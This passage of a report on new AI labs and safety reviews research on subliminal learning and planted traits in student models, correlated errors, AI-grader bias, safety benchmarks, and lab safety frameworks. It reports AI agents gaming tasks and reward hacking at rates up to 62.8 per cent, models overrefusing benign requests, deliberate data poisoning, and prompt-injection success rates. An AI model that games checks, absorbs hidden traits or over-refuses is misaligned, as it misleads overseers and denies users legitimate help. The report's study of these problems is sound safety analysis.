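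It also wouldn't show how much of Claude's influence remained in Inkling. Moonshot's own training would have changed whatever Kimi took from Claude, and Thinking Machines then trained Inkling with a long run of reinforcement learning. Multiplying the percentages at each step wouldn't measure what remained, because a few hundred examples can change a model's tone everywhere while thousands of others have no visible effect.

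Political censorship is a useful test of which traits a student model picks up from its teacher, because a Chinese model's answers might be expected to contain it. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that may be censored. The AI company Cognition then ran its own test for propaganda and censorship, and Thinking Machines reports that Inkling strongly resisted censorship. Either the Kimi examples contained little censorship or later training removed it. Either way, a developer that knows which trait to look for can address it.

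### Can a hidden trait travel with the data?

Some traits may be harder to spot. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from data with no visible connection to that preference.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a plain list in the required format. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it in many different ways to name its favourite animal. It named the owl 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Putting the same numbers in the prompt instead of training on them had no such effect, so the model wasn't simply decoding a message hidden in the lists.

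The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, a kind of training known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They had it generate numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

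A theorem in the paper helps to explain why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and one small training step towards some goal, such as liking owls, moves the teacher's parameters by d. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs change when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. For a squared-error penalty, the student's step is ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two steps is

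d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's step d pointed in the direction that increased its preference for owls. Unless the overlap between the student's step and d is exactly zero, a small enough step therefore increases the student's preference for owls too, even if every input was a request for numbers.

The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. If they didn't, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect that difference, and closing it wouldn't necessarily move the student towards liking owls. The theorem also covers only a single small step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas real training takes thousands of steps on sampled text, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

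The preference mostly failed to transfer when the researchers paired teachers and students from different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly had the same starting parameters. A much smaller test had a similar result. A student network trained only on images of random noise, imitating teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It still learned to recognize handwritten digits with more than 50 per cent accuracy, where guessing would get 10. A student whose starting parameters differed from the teacher's learned almost nothing.

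Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, so it doesn't share a starting point with Kimi K2.5. That makes it unlikely that a hidden preference of Kimi's reached Inkling through innocent-looking examples. The same goes for Claude and Kimi. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports that Cursor started from Kimi's weights for its coding model. If a company that did this also trained on Kimi's answers, the two models would share a starting point, and a hidden preference would be more likely to pass between them.

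A later paper, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025), traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts often did too. This suggests that accidental transfer is fragile, even between copies of the same model.

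Two papers from 2026 suggest that related effects can cross between models. *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov and colleagues, used ordinary requests instead of number lists. It reports that a planted preference reached several different models, even when another model had paraphrased every example. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Aden-Ali and colleagues, showed that just choosing certain examples from an ordinary dataset can give a model an unrelated trait, and that the same selection works on models with different designs. The researchers produced both effects deliberately. A preference can also show in more ways in ordinary text than in a list of numbers, such as through tone or choice of detail. So these results are better evidence that someone could tamper with shared training data than that Kimi accidentally passed anything hidden to Inkling.

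The shared starting point matters most for labs that use their own models as teachers. Beam's two teachers probably began as copies of one pretrained model, as did Microsoft's three specialists. If each lab's final student began from that same model, the theorem's main condition holds. Using in-house teachers avoids copying habits from other companies' models, but it makes hidden transfer from the lab's own models more likely. If Beam's capability teacher had learned to cheat during its reinforcement learning, Reflection could have removed every example of cheating from the data and still passed on some of the tendency. Testing the teacher before the merge would be a better safeguard than screening the data it generated.

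## How alike the models' errors and safety behaviour are

Shared web pages, suppliers and teacher models matter for safety if they make different labs' models fail in the same cases. The more strongly the models' failures are correlated, the less useful one model is as a check on another.

### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose one model fails on a fraction p of cases and another on a fraction q. Let X be 1 when the first model fails and 0 otherwise, and define Y in the same way for the second. The product XY is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of a joint failure. The covariance of X and Y is that probability minus pq. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives the correlation r. Rearranging gives

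P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If two models each fail in 5 per cent of cases and their failures are independent (r = 0), both fail in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the correlation is 0.5, both fail in about 2.6 per cent. The second model then fails in more than half of the cases where the first fails, compared with 5 per cent if their failures are independent.

The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical safety test that passes 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If two testers' mistakes are independent, an unsafe model passes both tests 4 per cent of the time. If their mistakes correlate at 0.5, it passes both 12 per cent of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.75. Two passes multiply them by about 23 when the testers are independent, but by only 7.7 with this correlation.

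### Models often choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. The wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent for random choices.

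Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and a mistake in the answer key makes models that know the right answer appear to share an error. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. So starting a new company does little by itself to make a model's errors independent, and improving the model tends to make its errors more like those of other models. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

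More recent models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the 2023 entrants xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, but it came out about three weeks before Inkling's release. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the correlation between errors (r in the formula above) was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was only slightly lower for pairs from different companies than for pairs from the same company, by 0.07 on the easier tests and 0.02 on the harder one.

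Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can hide how often a larger group of models fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. At least two different patterns fit these figures. In the first, no model is wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest, so all three never fail together. In the second, exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter.

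In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model built from the pairwise correlations had predicted a little over 2 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, though, and some of those problems may just be very hard. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when choosing from listed options, but every model failed on 10 of them when they had to write their own answers. This is a concern for safety work because a reviewer looking for dangers in a new system doesn't get a list of options.

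Adding more models helps surprisingly little when their errors are this similar. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates, where the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. A standard formula converts n correlated estimates into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

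With 30 estimates, this comes to 1.65. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different ones.

The models' forecasts look even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison probably exaggerates how much more alike the models are, because the human figures come from an earlier study and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

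*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) provides some contrary evidence from programming. It scores how often two models' programs fail together, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40, while the stronger GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80. This is the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found, perhaps because stronger models avoid the simple mistakes that weaker ones share. But even the pair with the most distinct failures failed together more often than chance.

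Using several models can still reduce failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But the paper treats different company names as weak evidence that models' errors are independent, because companies share training text, base models and tests. It recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors directly, and again whenever a developer updates a model.

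### Similar prose says little about shared mistakes

The best-known evidence that models are alike comes from open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of more than 70 models for 50 responses to each of 100 such requests. They turned every response into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical. For the 25 models they describe in detail, average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

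Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people would have been much more varied. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives some evidence that human judges, too, rate two answers as more alike overall when only their form is similar.

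For safety, it matters more whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored pairs on their shared wrong answers, with 0 meaning no more than chance. The pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning averaged 0.141 and the pairs furthest apart averaged 0.139, so similarity of meaning made practically no difference.

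A measure based on file compression tracked shared errors better. If two models' answers compress much more together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. After Tieman and Markou corrected for the mix of characters in each answer, the shared-error score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship is moderate and doesn't show that unusual writing causes independent errors. A new lab could therefore give its model a distinctive voice without removing any of the errors it shares with established labs' models. If Inkling sounded like Kimi, that would be weak evidence that it made Kimi's mistakes.

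### When one model grades another

Shared errors are harder to notice when a model grades the answers. Labs use AI graders, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling 2 Small, because having people read millions of answers would be too slow and expensive.

A model that grades another model can overrate it if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a grader and a student model answer the same 1,000 questions, and the grader marks the student's answers as correct when they match its own. The grader is wrong on 100 questions and the student on 200, so the student's true score is 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 20 questions and the grader gives the student about 73 per cent. If they are instead both wrong on 80 questions and give the same wrong answer on 48 of them, the grader marks those 48 as correct and penalizes only 20 right answers. The student then gets 82.8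 per cent, about ten points more, although its true score is still 80 per cent.

Kim and colleagues found that, on Helm, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

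κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results. They then average this over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. For questions with k options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

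where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If both are 0.8 and there are four options, the expected agreement is about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.79 would then give a κ of about 0.39. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

Nine models then marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. A model's marks correlated with its similarity to the grader, at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation reflected real accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble an accurate grader. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version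 of the questions.

These graders were open models from 2024. The bias was generally weaker in the larger ones, so it may also be weaker in today's best graders. However, the same paper reports that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Using an established lab's model as a safety grader is convenient for a new lab but makes its safety testing somewhat less independent. If the grader fails to detect an unusual route to a weapon, it will mark a description of that route as harmless, and the lab's report won't show the problem. If the same grader also supplies the reward in training, the new model learns to treat such answers as acceptable. Having people check a sample of the grader's decisions would reveal some of these errors.

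Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when the two were less alike. If a new lab's model made different mistakes from the incumbents' models, it would be useful for training or checking them, even if it were less capable overall.

### Safety scores vary much more than knowledge scores

Models that share data and make similar factual errors can still respond very differently to a dangerous request. Thinking Machines Lab's model card for Inkling gives results for nine models on two safety tests. FORTRESS has an adversarial set, designed to draw out dangerous help, and a benign set, which checks whether a model still answers harmless requests on similar subjects. StrongREJECT tests whether a model refuses forbidden requests. For comparison, the last column gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.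 Higher is better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS adversarial (%) | FORTRESS benign (%) | StrongREJECT (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0 | 55.1 | 98.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 94.1 |
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 | 87.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 | 86.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 | 89.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 91.1 |
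| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 88.8 |

The models' scores vary much more on the adversarial set, where they span 60 points, than on science, where they span about 7. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, are within two points of each other on science but 42 points apart on the adversarial set. Kimi K2.5 was one of the models that wrote Inkling's first post-training examples, but Inkling scored 24 points higher than Kimi on the adversarial set and did not end up with Kimi's level of resistance to these prompts.

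All nine models scored between 98.0 and 99.8 per cent on StrongREJECT, so it can't separate them. Kimi K2.6 came first on it but sixth on FORTRESS's adversarial set. Publishing only a StrongREJECT score would make a lab look as safe as any competitor and hide the differences that a harder test reveals.

A high adversarial score can also come from refusing too much. Claude Fable 5 had the best adversarial score but scored only 55.1 per cent on the benign set. A model can do well on both. In its card for Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines reports that the older Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 91.3 per cent on the adversarial set and 94.1 per cent on the benign one.

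The Inkling-Small card also lists MiniMax M2.7 at 86.3 per cent on the adversarial set and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 32.0. Anthropic accused both companies of distilling Claude. If these two models were among those trained this way, their safety behaviour still differed widely. Inkling-Small scored 71.6, about six points below Inkling, although both had the same post-training.

Thinking Machines ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the results. But it published results in which two closed models beat Inkling, and the gaps are too wide for small differences in setup to explain.

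### Cheating rates range from under 1 per cent to over 60

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. One of its 17 tests puts AI agents in 25 scenarios where they can get a good score without doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, from the 2023 entrant xAI.

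A company's age doesn't explain these results, since the highest rate came from an established company's model. Two other Google models did best on a different test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model. A company's result on one safety test is therefore a poor guide to how its other models will do on another.

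Press coverage of the tracker mentions no results for Thinking Machines or Reflection. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, which has invested in both labs. Nvidia's own models did badly, so favouritism towards them is unlikely to explain the results. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent may not mean much, but the difference between 4 and 60 per cent does.

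Gray Swan attributes cheating largely to training that rewards a model for passing a check, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In July 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and they also thought training and alignment techniques were responsible, CyberScoop reported. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half described this as wrong.

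Other tests found large differences in behaviour, though the rates depend on the tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, found cheating rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 offered little resistance to simulated requests for help with bioweapons and terrorist attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of false statements, and that some jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's own models.

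### Different scores can hide the same weak spots

The findings on errors and on conduct are compatible. Pretraining probably determines most of what a model knows, and labs pretrain on similar text. Post-training has more influence on whether a model refuses a request or fakes a result, and labs make different choices there. Two models that both get the date of a treaty wrong may behave very differently when they can easily cheat on a test, so the studies of factual errors don't show whether a new lab's model will behave like an established lab's.

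The studies of conduct mostly report how often each model fails, but two models with very different failure rates can still fail on the same prompts. If the FORTRESS scores are treated as pass rates, which is a simplification, Inkling fails on 22 per cent of the adversarial prompts and Kimi K2.5 on about 46 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 10 per cent. But Kimi might fail on every prompt that Inkling fails on, in which case both would fail on 22 per cent. The correlation between their failures would then be 0.58, higher than the averages Chen found for errors on knowledge tests in the 15-model pool. Kimi would then be useless for catching Inkling's failures, even though Inkling would be much safer overall.

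Averages can't show which of these is closer to the truth. That would take both models' results on each prompt, under the same conditions. Inkling, Beam and Kimi K2.5 all have open weights, so outside researchers could run this comparison now, but no published study appears to have measured how the failures of either new lab's model overlap with those of other models.

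## What each lab has promised to do about safety

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for models it may not have built yet. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the four incumbents and more than a dozen other AI companies each promised to publish one. Laws in Europe and California now refer to these documents, so their wording matters more than it used to.

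### How a framework turns a danger into a decision

Most frameworks name two to four dangers. The usual ones are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they write that a company should first decide how much risk it will accept. It should then choose a test result that would signal too much risk, and a level of protection it must reach if a model gets that result. If the company can't reach that level, it should stop developing or releasing the model.

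Suppose a company decides that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than one in 100,000 (all figures here are invented). The company can't observe that chance directly, so its experts estimate that the risk stays acceptable as long as the model solves fewer than 40 per cent of the problems on a test of laboratory skills. A determined user might get more out of the model than the testers did, so the company sets its threshold at 30 per cent. A model that scores 31 per cent then needs filters that block at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If the filters block only 95 per cent, the company has to delay the release.

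An open-weight developer has fewer ways to prevent misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the company's filters and train away its refusals. Its main remaining options are to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability or to keep the weights private.

A small company can write a basic safety framework quickly, because METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a template that anyone can copy. The template includes quick checks and fuller tests at set points during development, strong efforts to draw out everything a model can do, safety margins, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

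### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, based on practice in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries, to score the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise. A company got 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers gave more weight to criteria they thought more important, and the four dimensions below count equally towards the overall score.

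| Company | Identifying risks (%) | Analysing risks (%) | Treating risks (%) | Governance (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
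| Nvidia | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their safety rules. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. Each of those provisions has already been adopted by at least one company, so the others can't easily call them impractical.

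Some gaps are common across the industry. None of the twelve companies commits to a process for finding kinds of danger it hasn't already listed. All of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often use words like "severe" instead of measurable terms. Only Anthropic describes in detail an executive whose job is to oversee risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits.

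The study has several limits. SaferAI, which did the scoring, helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI had scored. The scores measure what a company has written down, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still get credit for having one.

A company can also ignore its own framework. xAI committed to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

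### The Future of Life Institute's grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what AI companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

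| Company | Started | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− | F | Yes |
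| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− | F | No |
| xAI | 2023 | F | 0.65 | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest area. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not, although Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had promised one at the Seoul summit.

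The index and the SaferAI study rank some companies differently. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index but a point behind it in the SaferAI study, which looked only at the wording of the frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework contains more phrases that leave the company free to decide later.

### Established labs have loosened their promises to pause

All four incumbents have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, according to the index. Anthropic used to promise such a pause but now promises only to consider one, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements in response to competitors, and the company's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the reviewers found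 that Meta had backtracked too. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together under terms others could verify. Neither specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional, because if the most careful lab stops alone, a less careful one may build the same dangerous system with weaker safeguards. However, two labs that would each pause if the other did can both carry on indefinitely.

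OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety. The institute had stopped collecting evidence by then. If OpenAI's account is right, a company can still pause after loosening its written promise to do so. Written commitments therefore seem to be a poor guide to what companies do, since xAI did less than it had promised and OpenAI may have done more.

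The established labs have weakened their safety commitments, which also makes it easier for a new lab to promise more than they do. A lab that promised today to stop at a fixed threshold, whatever its rivals did, would probably go further than any of the four.

### Did the youngest companies get the lowest grades because they are young?

All three F grades went to companies founded in 2023, the three youngest of the nine graded. If age had nothing to do with the grades, the three youngest would take the bottom three places about once in 84 times. This suggests a link between age and grades, but people noticed the pattern only after seeing the grades, and the three companies have other things in common that could explain it.

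None of them answered the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them. But Alibaba Cloud didn't answer either, and its score was almost the same as Z.ai's, which did. xAI had answered in the previous round, and its grade fell from D to F when it stopped. Not answering may have lowered its grade, particularly as its score was only 0.05 below a D−. The reviewers also had more specific complaints, such as the lack of any data on whether xAI's models could do AI research.

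Publishing model weights could also help explain the low grades, because it makes some indicators harder to meet, such as preventing users from training away a model's safeguards. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish weights, but so do Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which got D−, and xAI got an F even though it keeps its leading models closed. Size explains even less, since Meta and Alibaba Cloud are part of much larger businesses than Anthropic but scored far lower, and xAI belongs to SpaceX.

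The index's reviewers relied mainly on public information, which the institute acknowledges makes it hard to tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't disclose its practices. The criteria also reflect the institute's views. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

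The grades for current harms depend largely on safety tests of the models and on reported incidents, so they help to show how a company behaves, apart from what it has documented. xAI and Mistral got an F and DeepSeek a D−, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C−. Missing documents therefore can't be the only reason for the low overall grades of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Being new doesn't fully explain poor grades for current harms either, since Meta, an established company, also got a D−.

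New labs don't automatically catch up with established ones as they get older. Of those that entered in 2023, Mistral and DeepSeek still had no published safety framework after about three years, and xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous index. Meta rose from sixth to fourth over the same period, roughly half a year, so a company can improve its grade fairly quickly if it wants to.

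The institute has not graded any company founded since 2024. It chose companies largely by how their models ranked in April 2026, three months before Thinking Machines released Inkling and six months before Reflection released Beam's weights. The new labs' own publications are therefore the main evidence of what they have promised.

### What would make Thinking Machines hold back a model?

Thinking Machines set out its policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, after it had already published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The company describes several kinds of access it could grant before publishing a model's weights:

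1. Organizations that defend computer systems can use the model early, to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it.
2. Vetted defenders can retrain the model on the company's servers to build protective tools.
3. Vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings.
4. The public can use it while the company watches for misuse.

The company can enforce its safeguards and cut off a user while it hosts the model, but not once the weights are public. Thinking Machines says these steps don't automatically lead to the release of the weights.

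But the document sets no condition that would definitely stop a release. Thinking Machines says it hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes in a model should halt the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions as it learns from its models. Until then, release decisions depend on the judgment of people the document doesn't name.

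Thinking Machines' testing was more concrete. The company tested harmful requests alongside similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. It also retrained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, as a malicious user might, then tested them on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It found these versions were no more capable of causing harm than existing open-weight models. Its four outside testers covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control.

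Thinking Machines also has a research idea for keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of models. Much of this knowledge comes from specific documents about materials, conditions and procedures, and a developer could remove those documents before pretraining. This would suit open models particularly well because the protection wouldn't depend on refusals. The company cites early experiments in which such filtering lowered scores on dangerous tasks without harming unrelated abilities, but acknowledges that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

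### The staged release of Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines applied its policy to Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026. It planned to withhold the weights for about a week, until outside testers had finished. The company said at the launch that customers could retrain the model through Tinker in the meantime but couldn't download the versions they made.

This restriction was real because the company could have withdrawn the model if the testers had found a serious problem during that week, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. But the arrangement had flaws. Before the tests were complete, the company announced when it expected to release the weights, so it presumably expected the model to pass. A week is also very little time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. And Tinker's customers could already retrain the model during the outside testing.

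It is unconfirmed whether the weights came out on schedule. A delay would be more informative than an on-time release, because it might show that a test result had changed the company's plans.

The next model, Inkling 2 Mini, came out on 20 November. Its weights were available that day, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), so any restricted stage must have come before the public launch.

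### Reflection releases by default but may withhold a model

In its October 2025 funding announcement, Reflection AI rejected "security through obscurity" and promised evaluations before release, research on preventing misuse, and standards for responsible deployment. It didn't say what result would count as too dangerous.

Reflection has since published a safety framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) reports that the company releases models openly by default, but that the framework allows it to withhold a model that poses severe risks nobody could reverse after release. Reflection had this framework by late November, six weeks after releasing its first model's weights, whereas Mistral and DeepSeek, both about three years old, still had none in June.

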